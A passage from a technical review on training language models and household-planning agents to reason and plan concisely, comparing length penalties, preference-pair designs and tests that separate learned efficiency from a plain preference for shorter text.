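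The other three methods don't use preference pairs. One averages the weights of a long-reasoning and a short-reasoning model, without further training. Another trains the model to imitate the shortest correct solution out of eight. The last uses reinforcement learning with a much lower limit on response length and a length reward. This reward depends on x, the position of a response's length between the shortest (0) and longest (1) responses to the same problem. A correct response gets 0.5 − x. A wrong response gets the same amount if it is negative and zero otherwise, so it earns no bonus for being short.

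Reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy for the tokens used, reaching 60.8% on AIME 2024 with an average of 3,272 tokens. The team ranks it above DPO and weight averaging but shows DPO's results only as points on a chart. The team also reports no run with only one of the two kinds of negative example, so the separate effect of the long correct answers is unknown. The team's main long-reasoning model scored 77.5% on the same test. The difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much accuracy was lost to shortening, because shortening started from a model chosen for its balance of accuracy and length.

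In the DPO version, every rejected text is longer than the preferred one, so by the earlier calculation the model can lower its loss on every pair just by favouring shorter text. A wrong answer that is shorter than the shortest correct one is never a negative example, so no pair directly penalises stopping too early.

### Pairs that compare stopping points

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SKIP*, include hasty wrong answers among their negatives. After each sentence of a model's reasoning, they insert the words "The answer is" and let the model finish. In one of their examples, a teacher with $100 buys calculators for $8, $16 and $48, and the question is how much change she gets. The model's answer depends on where they interrupt it:

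- after a sentence that only announces the plan: $100, which is wrong
- after the list of the three prices: $28, which is correct, because the model does the remaining sums on the spot
- after adding up the prices: $72, which is wrong
- after subtracting the total from $100: $28, which is correct

They turn such results into preference pairs. If a short version is wrong and a longer one is correct, they prefer the longer one, which encourages the model to keep reasoning. If the short version is correct, they prefer it whether or not the longer one is correct, which encourages the model to stop.

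When both versions are correct, they use the pair only if the model answered wrongly at an even earlier stopping point, which excludes problems it can answer immediately. The calculator problem qualifies because the model wrongly answered $100 after the first sentence.

The researchers tested this condition by training Llama-3.1-8B with and without it. In the table, "best of 1" and "best of 8" are imitation baselines that differ in how many answers they sampled per problem. SKIP-1 and SKIP-8 use half of the training problems for the corresponding imitation stage and the other half to build preference pairs.

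| Training | GSM8K: accuracy | Tokens | MATH: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 240.4 | 46.6% | 479.5 |
| Imitation, best of 1 | 81.6% | 154.0 | 46.3% | 418.5 |
| SKIP-1, with the condition | 82.9% | 115.2 | 47.8% | 398.2 |
| SKIP-1, without it | 82.1% | 101.7 | 43.7% | 380.6 |
| Imitation, best of 8 | 83.4% | 127.1 | 45.1% | 374.3 |
| SKIP-8, with the condition | 84.4% | 119.0 | 46.7% | 367.9 |
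| SKIP-8, without it | 82.4% | 97.6 | 45.4% | 338.0 |

Without the condition, answers became 4% to 18% shorter, but accuracy fell in all four comparisons. The largest loss, 4.1 points, came with one of the smallest savings, about 18 tokens per answer on MATH. Lin and colleagues suggest that the extra pairs come from simple questions that need little thought, and that training on them produces "lazy thinking habits".

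That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Dropping the condition also lets in more pairs that favour stopping, so their share of the data rises unless the researchers hold it fixed. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues found that a larger share of pairs favouring the longer correct answer produced longer reasoning and higher accuracy. The change in proportions could account for some of the loss, even if the simple questions did no special harm.

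Another of their comparisons gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. They removed the text shared by the two answers in each pair from the DPO loss and reported slightly better results, with accuracy differing by 0.1 to 0.9 points. This step should change almost nothing, because the terms for a shared beginning cancel in DPO anyway. The 0.8-point drop on GSM8K in the table is within that range, but the drops of 4.1 and 2.0 points are well outside it.

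Compared with the untrained Llama model, SKIP roughly halved the length of GSM8K answers and lost one to three points of accuracy. The loss was greater on tasks outside the training data. When SKIP-1 was trained on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 72.2% on questions about dates and from 69% to 63.1% on StrategyQA, whose questions require several facts. Training by imitation alone gave lower scores on both, at 66.9% and 51.3%, so the preference stage probably did not cause the loss.

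### Does training cut repetition or necessary work?

Much written reasoning may be unnecessary, but it is hard to tell in advance which part. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) cut off a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on MATH500 and made it answer immediately. With the first three quarters of its reasoning, the model still solved over 90% of the problems it had solved with all of it. With half, it solved about three quarters of them, and with one quarter, nearly half. They conclude that later steps contribute little, but the same figures imply that the model needed the second half of its reasoning for about one in four of those problems.

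*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared responses of different lengths that three sizes of Qwen3 gave to the same problems. On problems that a model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy was highest near the average length of its correct responses and fell when responses were much shorter or longer. On easier problems, accuracy stayed high at almost any length, and on harder ones it stayed low. An average over mostly easy problems can therefore hide a drop in accuracy on problems that a model solves only some of the time.

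A fixed reward for brevity can also stop working during training. He and colleagues gave each response 1 point if it was correct and subtracted its length as a fraction of the maximum. Qwen3-4B's responses at first got shorter with no loss of accuracy, but later grew longer again, mainly because the wrong ones did. The researchers conjecture that continued pressure for brevity damaged the model's ability to complete a valid solution. Negative scores, which Fatemi and colleagues argue can lengthen output, may also have contributed.

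He and colleagues therefore choose separately for each problem whether to reward shorter or longer responses. They sort the sampled responses by length and reward brevity if the shorter half is more accurate, or length if the longer half is. Even if length had no real effect, the halves would differ in accuracy 73% of the time with eight responses and a success rate of 50%, so many of these choices must be due to chance. Those should mostly cancel out over many problems. Models trained this way used up to 37% fewer tokens than the untrained model, averaged over several tests, and scored up to four points higher on a 2026 competition than models trained with plain GRPO.

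Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025), in *Sample More to Think Less*, examined repeated responses by one model to the AIME 2025 problems. Longer responses were more likely to be wrong on 72% of the problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. This doesn't show that length caused the errors, because a model that has made a mistake may keep writing. But pairs labelled only by outcome can still favour brevity in mathematics, even when both responses come from the same model and the same problem.

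Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately use this difference in *QLPO*. For each problem, their method samples 16 responses and trains on eight, with about the same proportion of correct responses as in the full sample. It favours short responses by three to one among the correct ones, and long responses by the same ratio among the wrong ones. The reward still depends only on the answer. This is like choosing outcome-only preference pairs in which the failure is usually longer.

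Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most accurate of the trained models, wrote 29% less on GSM8K than after plain GRPO and 27% less on AIME 2024. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 96.1% on GSM8K and from 83.3% to 82.1% on AIME. Across five models and the three hardest tests, accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 points, and in several cases it rose. Sampling more responses did not by itself shorten the text. For two smaller models, GRPO trained on all 16 responses produced longer text than GRPO with eight.

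Part of QLPO's saving comes from shorter failed attempts. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrong responses became 38% shorter and correct ones 23% shorter. The 23% figure is the closer counterpart to the number of steps in successful attempts. Chen, Chen and colleagues also warn against removing all long correct responses from training, because they may contain reasoning needed for hard problems.

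*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes a penalty aimed at repetition. If the final answer is correct, the model loses reward equal to the share of the text that comes after its first correct answer. The model isn't penalized for correcting a wrong first answer. The table compares training with this penalty to other kinds of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B. The penalty that compares a response's length with the lengths of other responses is the length reward from *Kimi k1.5*, applied to Qwen3-8B.

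| Training | MATH-500: accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2025: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 4,837 | 68.5% | 17,402 |
| No length penalty | 94.0% | 4,388 | 67.0% | 15,707 |
| Length compared with other responses | 92.2% | 1,734 | 50.2% | 7,475 |
| Text after the first correct answer | 94.0% | 3,098 | 63.9% | 13,017 |

The penalty based on relative length cut tokens by 64% on MATH-500 and lowered the score by 1.4 points. On AIME 2025, it cut tokens by 57% and lowered the score by 18.3 points. The much larger drop from a similar cut is strong evidence that on hard problems the model had stopped doing some of the reasoning it needed.

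Penalising only the text after a correct answer reduced accuracy much less, but accuracy still fell by 4.6 points on AIME 2025. It fell by 1.5 points there even when training included no length penalty, perhaps because training limited responses to 16,384 tokens, fewer than the untrained model used on average. With the targeted penalty, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on AIME 2024 and held at every level of difficulty on MATH-500. The model also stated the correct answer fewer times per response, so at least part of the saving came from reduced repetition.

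This penalty has a hindsight bias too. When a model checks an answer, it usually doesn't know whether the answer is right, but the penalty applies only if it was. Suppose a check would take up 40% of the text and never spoil a correct answer. If the first answer is right 95% of the time, the penalty for checking lowers expected reward by 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, while repairs can raise it by at most 0.05, so the model should stop. If the first answer is right half the time, the penalty lowers expected reward by 0.2, and checking is worthwhile if it repairs more than 40% of the wrong answers. The reward can thus teach a model to check more when its answer is less likely to be right, provided the model can estimate that likelihood.

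A model could also lower the penalty by padding the text before its first correct answer, because the penalty measures the share of the text that comes after that answer. If the answer comes after 600 tokens and 400 more follow, the penalty is 0.4. Adding 400 needless tokens before the answer lowers it to 0.29. The trained models' outputs still got shorter on average, so the incentive to pad evidently didn't dominate.

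### What carries over to plans

Much of the waste in written mathematical reasoning comes after the first correct answer. Household plans have no steps after success if the simulator ends the episode as soon as the agent satisfies the goal predicate. Their wasted steps come earlier, such as the second wash and the walk back to the countertop in the apple task. Learning to stop after reaching an answer would not remove these steps.

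Cutting an action also has different consequences from cutting a sentence. When Lin and colleagues interrupted the calculator solution after the list of prices, the model could still do the missing sums from the same prices. But an agent that doesn't open the fridge can't put the apple inside, however well it has reasoned, and if it doesn't look at the countertop, it may never find out where the apple is. An agent's mistakes are also harder to undo. A model can correct a wrong line of mathematics by writing more tokens, but a wrong purchase may be final, so checking before acting can be more useful than checking a written answer.

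The mathematics results apply more directly to the reasoning that agents write between actions. But using fewer tokens does not necessarily shorten the plan, as DEPO's results on WebShop showed.

Lin and colleagues' method of building pairs could also work for plans, because it penalises both stopping too early and going on too long. A developer could take the nine-step apple plan, delete one action at a time and run each shortened plan in the simulator. The shortened plan would be the preferred example if it works and the rejected one if it fails, with the original as the other half of the pair. RoboEvolve does not test its clipped plans in this way.

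Only three of the nine deletions leave a working plan, so using all nine pairs would push the model towards longer plans on average. To stop length from predicting the label, the developer would need equal numbers of pairs where the shorter plan is better and pairs where the longer plan is better. Searches would need separate treatment, because deleting a step that checks an empty drawer leaves a working plan even if checking the drawer was reasonable.

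## Tests of whether models learn efficiency or surface features

A model trained with padded plans as negative examples may write shorter plans because it has learned to recognise waste or only that shorter text is preferred. A lower step count fits both explanations. An experiment can distinguish them only by separating features, such as waste and length, that always occurred together in the training pairs. Researchers have done this mainly for chat and question answering, where they can change the length or style of an answer without changing its content.

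### Short answers preferred to long ones

*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions about 265 articles from memory. The model trained first on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about the articles, then on 52,582 preference pairs. In each pair, the preferred text was a reference answer with brief reasoning, and the rejected text was the model's own answer to the same question.

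In the multiple-choice pairs, preferred answers averaged 61 words and rejected ones 135, and the rejected answer was longer in 98.1% of pairs. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct, so most pairs differed mainly in style. These pairs resemble padded pairs, in which both plans reach the goal and the rejected one is longer.

The table shows what the model wrote on 4,609 test questions when prompted to reason before answering. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two texts instead of an ever larger one. SamPO computes the DPO loss from the same number of tokens in each text by sampling randomly from the longer one. SD-DPO is Yamamoto and Kawahara's method.

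| Training | Mean words | Median words | Answers in the required format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28 | 11 | 95.4% | 56.2% |
| DPO | 15 | 5 | 97.1% | 54.6% |
| DPO, double the learning rate | 223 | 35 | 63.9% | 47.0% |
| IPO | 19 | 7 | 54.8% | 46.0% |
| KTO | 2 | 2 | 100.0% | 54.5% |
| SamPO | 2 | 2 | 99.6% | 57.3% |
| SD-DPO, half of the pairs | 200 | 140 | 93.1% | 59.2% |
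| SD-DPO, all pairs | 382 | 150 | 93.4% | 58.0% |

DPO cut the average answer from 28 words to 15. On one question, the answer shrank from "Answer: B. It was out of order" to "Answer: B." KTO and SamPO left only the chosen letter. The paper's text says the same of IPO, but its length data show a mean of 19 words and many malformed answers.

The preferred examples were shorter than the rejected ones, but they all contained reasoning and were about four times as long as the answers the model gave after DPO. So the model learned to shorten its answers rather than to imitate the preferred examples. A planner trained to prefer seven-step plans to nine-step ones could likewise shorten its plans too much and leave out a step it needs.

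The shortening did not clearly hurt performance here. The model had mostly skipped its reasoning even before preference training, and DPO's loss of 1.6 points is within the variation that Yamamoto and Kawahara found between repeated runs of their own method. Unlike a plan, a multiple-choice answer can be shortened to a single letter and still be usable.

SamPO's loss counts the same number of tokens from the long text as from the short one, yet the model still learned to give two-word answers. Yamamoto and Kawahara suspect that long answers no longer lose probability in proportion to their length, so the model produces the shortest text that satisfies the format, but they have not tested this.

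Doubling the learning rate with the same pairs made answers longer instead of shorter. They averaged 223 words, and more than a third no longer had the required format. Average length can therefore rise because output is degrading, even when the pairs favour short text.

### Reversing pairs whose rejected answer is correct

SD-DPO is designed to cancel the influence of style. Another language model judges whether each rejected answer is factually correct. If it is, SD-DPO swaps the labels, so that the model's own long answer becomes the preferred one; otherwise, training proceeds as usual. The swapped pairs get a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is factually wrong.

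When p is one third, that weight is one half. Out of every three pairs, one pushes the model towards the reference style with a strength of 1 and two push it away with a strength of ½ each. These pushes cancel, while the difference between right and wrong answers remains. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair.

The best version answered 59.2% of the questions correctly. Discarding the pairs whose rejected answers were correct, instead of swapping them, gave at most 56.1% at the same learning rate, so swapping seems to have helped. But both figures come from the best checkpoint of a single run, which makes the advantage less certain. At the end of training, SD-DPO averaged 56.8% over three runs, barely above the 56.2% before preference training.

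A second experiment, on facts that change over time, gave clearer results. A typical question was which team a footballer played for in a given period. The preferred answers averaged three words, and the rejected ones were the models' own answers. The table compares the three models.

| Model | Rejected answers that were correct | Accuracy before | After DPO | After SD-DPO | Mean words before | After DPO | After SD-DPO |
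|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% | 6 | 40 | 272 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% | 7 | 3 | 33 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 27% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% | 10 | 3 | 10 |

DPO most harmed the two models whose rejected answers were mostly correct. This is consistent with DPO making correct content less likely along with the unwanted style. Using padded plans as negative examples carries a similar risk, since most of their actions are correct.

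After DPO, the median length of Llama's answers fell from 4 words to 3, although the mean was 40. About 1.9% of the answers ran past 1,000 words, and these alone account for at least 19 words of the mean.

As a side effect, SD-DPO made answers verbose. On the articles, answers grew to an average of 200 words halfway through the data and 382 at the end, when 14% exceeded 1,000 words. Many of these gave the answer early and then repeated a sentence until they reached the length limit. On the changing facts, 18.4% of Llama's answers exceeded 1,000 words. The scoring accepted any answer that contained the right fact and did not contradict it, so the extra length did not lower the score.

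Two details of the method may contribute. An extra term keeps the long correct answers from becoming less likely than they were at the start, but it doesn't cover the short reference answers. The loss also leaves out the end-of-text marker. In early runs that included it, the swapped pairs made the model less likely to stop, and most outputs ran to the length limit.

Part of the gain in accuracy may come from the change in style. The model answered with a wrong letter, both before preference training and after DPO, when asked why a character in a story couldn't use his own bathroom. After SD-DPO, it retold the story at length and then chose correctly. Writing out what it remembers may help a model find the answer, so the experiment does not fully separate learning facts from learning to write more.

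### Length bias in the other direction

Length bias first became known for making chat models verbose. Liu and colleagues modified DPO to give less weight to tokens beyond the length of the shorter text in each pair, then compared it with ordinary DPO on models from three families. Models trained with their version gave answers 10–40% shorter and scored better on several benchmarks, including one designed not to favor long answers.

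Other researchers had attributed the verbosity to training data in which preferred answers were usually longer. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's data, preferred answers were usually shorter, and typical answers became shorter after training. The results suggest that the preference pairs largely determine whether models come to favor longer or shorter answers. They fit less well with Liu and colleagues' argument that a longer rejected text need not make short text more likely, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle the matter.

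Liu and colleagues also found that more capable models were less sensitive to length. If that holds for planning, a stronger planner may rely on length less than experiments with small models suggest.

### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that judge answers favour length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the results to remove it. The study compared these two versions instead of using the original answer, so both had been rewritten by the model. A developer could treat padded plans similarly, using the same program to insert steps and then remove them, so that traces of the program don't reveal which plan is the negative example.

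Three people judged each pair. The models' choices conflicted with the majority in 39.4% of cases, averaged over the five features. Four reward models conflicted with the majority most often on jargon and vagueness, at over 50%. A feature's presence correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) but positively with a reward model's (0.36).

A small imbalance in the training data may be enough to cause this. When only one of two training answers used jargon, annotators preferred the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. This evidence is only suggestive because Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't retrain the models on balanced data to see if the bias disappeared. In padded pairs, the imbalance is total because the rejected plan is always longer.

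They then built negatives much as one builds padded plans, by taking answers that annotators had already rejected and exaggerating one feature in each. They trained the reward models to prefer the original chosen answer to these negatives. The table shows how often the reward models disagreed with people before and after this training.

| Feature | Change in disagreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
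| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The improvement was smallest for length, the feature closest to padding. With 100 questions per feature, that 3.4-point improvement could be due to chance. The increases for lists and flattery are of a similar size, but Bharadwaj and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for them. Before the correction, the reward models preferred lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so the new negatives overcorrected them. Training against repetition could similarly harm an agent that already repeats actions only when it should. The analogy is limited because the reward models only judged answers and did not write them.

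### Reversing the cue

A harder test is to train a model on pairs in which an irrelevant feature correlates with quality, then reverse the correlation. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) did this with invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as building age, lobby size and number of employees, correlated with quality in the training data.

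A language model trained with DPO chose the better hotel in 92% of new pairs like those in training. Its accuracy fell to 74% when irrelevant details no longer correlated with quality, and to 64% when the correlation was reversed. Testing only on pairs like those in training would not have revealed this drop.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. Moya and colleagues prove that irrelevant features keep a weight even with unlimited pairs, in a simplified model where a text's log probability is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant. In a small neural network, accuracy under the reversed relationship stayed near 25% however many pairs they added. Producing a million padded plans with the same program would therefore not make length a less useful shortcut.

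Their analysis also shows that equal average lengths are not enough. Suppose that in half of the pairs, the preferred plan has one redundant action fewer but is one step longer overall. In the other half, it has three redundant actions fewer and is one step shorter. Preferred and rejected plans then have the same average length. Let c be the number of redundant actions saved and s the number of steps saved. While the gaps in implicit reward remain small, the DPO loss is lowest when it gives every pair the same gap. The weights that do this are proportional to

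½c − ½s,

which equals 1 for both kinds of pair. The minus sign means that, between two plans with equally many redundant actions, the model would prefer the longer one. Length has acquired a weight because it varies with the amount of waste. To avoid this, a developer can match the lengths within every pair, or make the difference in length unrelated to the difference in waste.

To address this, Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of equally good texts with a label chosen at random. If the model already prefers one text, training on ties weakens that preference. Adding ties between equally good hotels with very different irrelevant details raised accuracy under the reversed relationship from 64% to 87%, while accuracy on familiar pairs stayed at 92%.

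Some ties are much more useful than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) selected the ties on which a DPO-trained model showed the strongest preference. They added 500 of these in a similar hotel task with a small Llama model, and accuracy was 92.1% when the relationship was reversed, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In another task, safe answers contained more emojis than unsafe ones during training but usually fewer in the test. Accuracy on that task was 68.4% with the selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

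Developers could also use this selection method to test planners. They could collect pairs of plans with identical actions but different wording and see which pairs the trained model ranks far apart. A large gap would show that the model relies on wording.

Ties are harder to construct when plans differ in their number of steps. Two wordings of the same seven actions are equally good, apart from their length in tokens, but a seven-step plan and a nine-step plan are equally good only if the two extra steps are worth taking. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties. According to the discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about this research, ties can correct only for what the person or program judging equality can detect. If a checker can't recognise an unnecessary search, some of the pairs it labels as ties will favour plans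 that include one.

### Testing the same waste in new words

A test for plans should also change the wording, because in the paraphrase experiment by Razin and colleagues, a DPO-style implicit reward ranked reworded answers the wrong way round. They prove an extreme version of the problem, in which all training answers are a single token long and the model's internal representations stay fixed. Training then never changes the difference in implicit reward between two tokens absent from the training answers. Accuracy on pairs of such tokens stays at 50%, even if their meanings are close to those of the training answers.

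An explicit reward can carry the lesson over to new tokens if texts with similar meanings have similar representations.

They also compared the explicit and implicit rewards on ordinary chat data, using six models with up to 8 billion parameters. They paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish, to change the wording but not the meaning. Both rewards lost some accuracy on these versions, but the explicit reward was usually more accurate. However, the implicit reward did well on mathematics and code, which shows that it had not learned wording alone.

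For plans, this suggests testing on a simulator with renamed commands. An agent that has learned not to "clean" an apple twice may still "rinse" it twice. If its performance drops only under the new names, wording is a likely cause. Such a drop could also mean that the agent struggles with unfamiliar commands, so the experiment needs an untrained copy of the agent for comparison.

### Evidence that differences can teach quality

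*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports evidence that preference training can teach more than style, although the results so far could suggest otherwise. It applies DPO to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model already trained by imitation, using pairs whose preferred answers come from models with only 3 billion parameters. The hypothesis is that the preferred answer must be better than the rejected one, but neither has to be very good.

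The model trained with preferred answers from a small Qwen model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official Tülu 3 version, whose preference data relied on much stronger models. Preferred answers from a small Llama model raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 5.5 points. That Llama model was worse at GSM8K than the model it helped to train, so copying its answers is unlikely to explain the gain.

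This conflicts less with *Style-Debiased DPO* than it may seem to, because in both experiments the trained model went beyond its preferred examples. In one, it became better at mathematics than the model that wrote the examples, and in the other, its answers became shorter than the examples. DPO can extend any consistent difference between preferred and rejected answers, whether in quality, style or both. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's multiple-choice data, length differed in the same direction in 98% of pairs, but only about a third of the rejected answers were factually wrong, so style was the more consistent difference.

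The gain on GSM8K also doesn't show what the model learned. Better reasoning would raise the score, but writing out more of the working or stating the final answer more clearly might raise it too.

Padded plans are a harder case than either experiment because every rejected plan is both more wasteful and longer than the preferred one. Both differences appear in every pair, so consistency alone doesn't make a model more likely to learn one than the other. The optimistic result from chat and mathematics therefore can't be assumed to hold for padded plans without a test that separates avoiding waste from preferring short plans.

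### A decisive test for plans

A developer could test the claim in *Growing Through Experience* that padded negatives teach compact plans by combining these methods. The test needs a simulated household and a planning program that finds the shortest solution to each task. It starts with several copies of one agent, all trained by imitation, and gives them the same number of DPO updates on the same tasks. Each copy gets different pairs:

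- Without padding: successful plans against failed ones.
- Repeated operations: the same pairs, except that half of the failed plans are replaced by copies of the successful plan with one operation repeated, such as a second wash.
- Padded wording: the same, but the replacements keep the successful plan's actions and add needless words to the reasoning.
- Matched length: the replacements are pairs of plan segments with equal numbers of actions and words, of which only one makes full use of its actions.

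For the apple task, a matched pair could begin just after the first wash. The preferred plan would be "go to the fridge, open the fridge", and the rejected plan would be "clean apple 1, go to the fridge". Both have two actions, so a model couldn't tell them apart by counting steps. The developer would also add words to the reasoning in the shorter text until the token counts matched.

Comparing the second agent with the first shows the effect of the padded plans. The third shows how much of that effect comes from penalising long text. The fourth shows whether an agent can learn to avoid waste when length does not distinguish wasteful plans from efficient ones.

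The tests must separate features that occurred together in training. The table gives the expected behaviour of an agent that learned only one of these features. "Length" means preferring short text, "wording" means avoiding particular phrases or commands found in the padded plans, and "repetition" means never doing the same thing twice.

| Test | Learned efficiency | Learned length | Learned wording | Learned repetition |
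|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks with the trained kind of padding | avoids it | avoids it | avoids it | avoids it |
| The same padding, with all commands renamed | avoids it | avoids it | no longer avoids it | avoids it |
| Unseen padding, such as opening drawers with the apple already in view | avoids it | avoids it | does not avoid it | does not avoid it |
| A wordy plan with the fewest possible steps, against a terse plan with needless searches | prefers the wordy plan | prefers the terse plan | no consistent preference | no consistent preference |
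| Segments of equal length, one with a needless search | prefers the useful segment | no preference | no consistent preference | no preference |
| Tasks that require repetition, such as washing three apples | repeats as needed | may leave out repetitions | may avoid a necessary command | leaves out repetitions |
| Tasks whose shortest plan is long | completes them without extra steps | skips steps or stops early | mostly unaffected | mostly unaffected |

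All four agents behave alike in the first row, so a developer who tests only with the padding program used for training can't tell what the agent learned. Testing with unseen padding isn't enough either, because an agent that simply prefers short text would also pass.

An agent could also learn to take few steps while ignoring the number of words. It would choose the wordy plan in the fourth row, as an efficient agent would. It would differ from an efficient agent on the tasks with long solutions, where it would skip necessary actions, and on the equal-length segments, where it would have no preference.

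Real agents will probably learn a mixture of efficiency and surface features, so tests should measure how much each one matters. Moya and colleagues measure this as the difference between two accuracies, and the same method works for plans. Suppose an agent ranks the more efficient plan higher in 95% of pairs when that plan is also the shorter text, but in only 35% when it is the longer text. The gap of 60 percentage points measures the agent's reliance on text length. An agent that ignored text length would have a gap of about zero. In Moya and colleagues' neural network, the corresponding gap was about 70 points after ordinary training and 45 after adding ties.

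The rows that compare two given texts measure only how the agent ranks plans. Razin and colleagues found that a model can rank routes correctly without being able to produce one, so the agent must also carry out tasks itself. The main results should be its success rate and, on tasks that all the agents solve, its number of redundant actions, sorted by Ding and colleagues' categories. Counting only total steps would make a skipped check look like an improvement.

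Starting some attempts in the middle of a detour should also reveal whether training on whole padded plans has made the correct actions after a detour less likely. For instance, the agent could start back at the countertop holding a clean apple. An efficient agent should go straight to the fridge.

The test needs enough tasks and repeated training runs to distinguish a real difference from chance. With 400 tasks and a success rate near 80%, the difference between two independent results has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so a three-point gap could easily be due to chance. Variation between training runs adds to this uncertainty.

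Some earlier experiments cover parts of the design. The agents in *DeLoop* still made useful repeated calls after training, which is evidence that they had not learned a blanket rule never to repeat, but the study did not test them on needless searches or on terse but wasteful plans. Gao and colleagues used pairs of equally long action groups, which resemble the fourth set above, but did not report a count of needless steps. Tajwar and colleagues found a gain on a task with a fixed number of turns, which a preference for short attempts can't explain, but the task did not measure whether the agent had learned to leave out needless steps.
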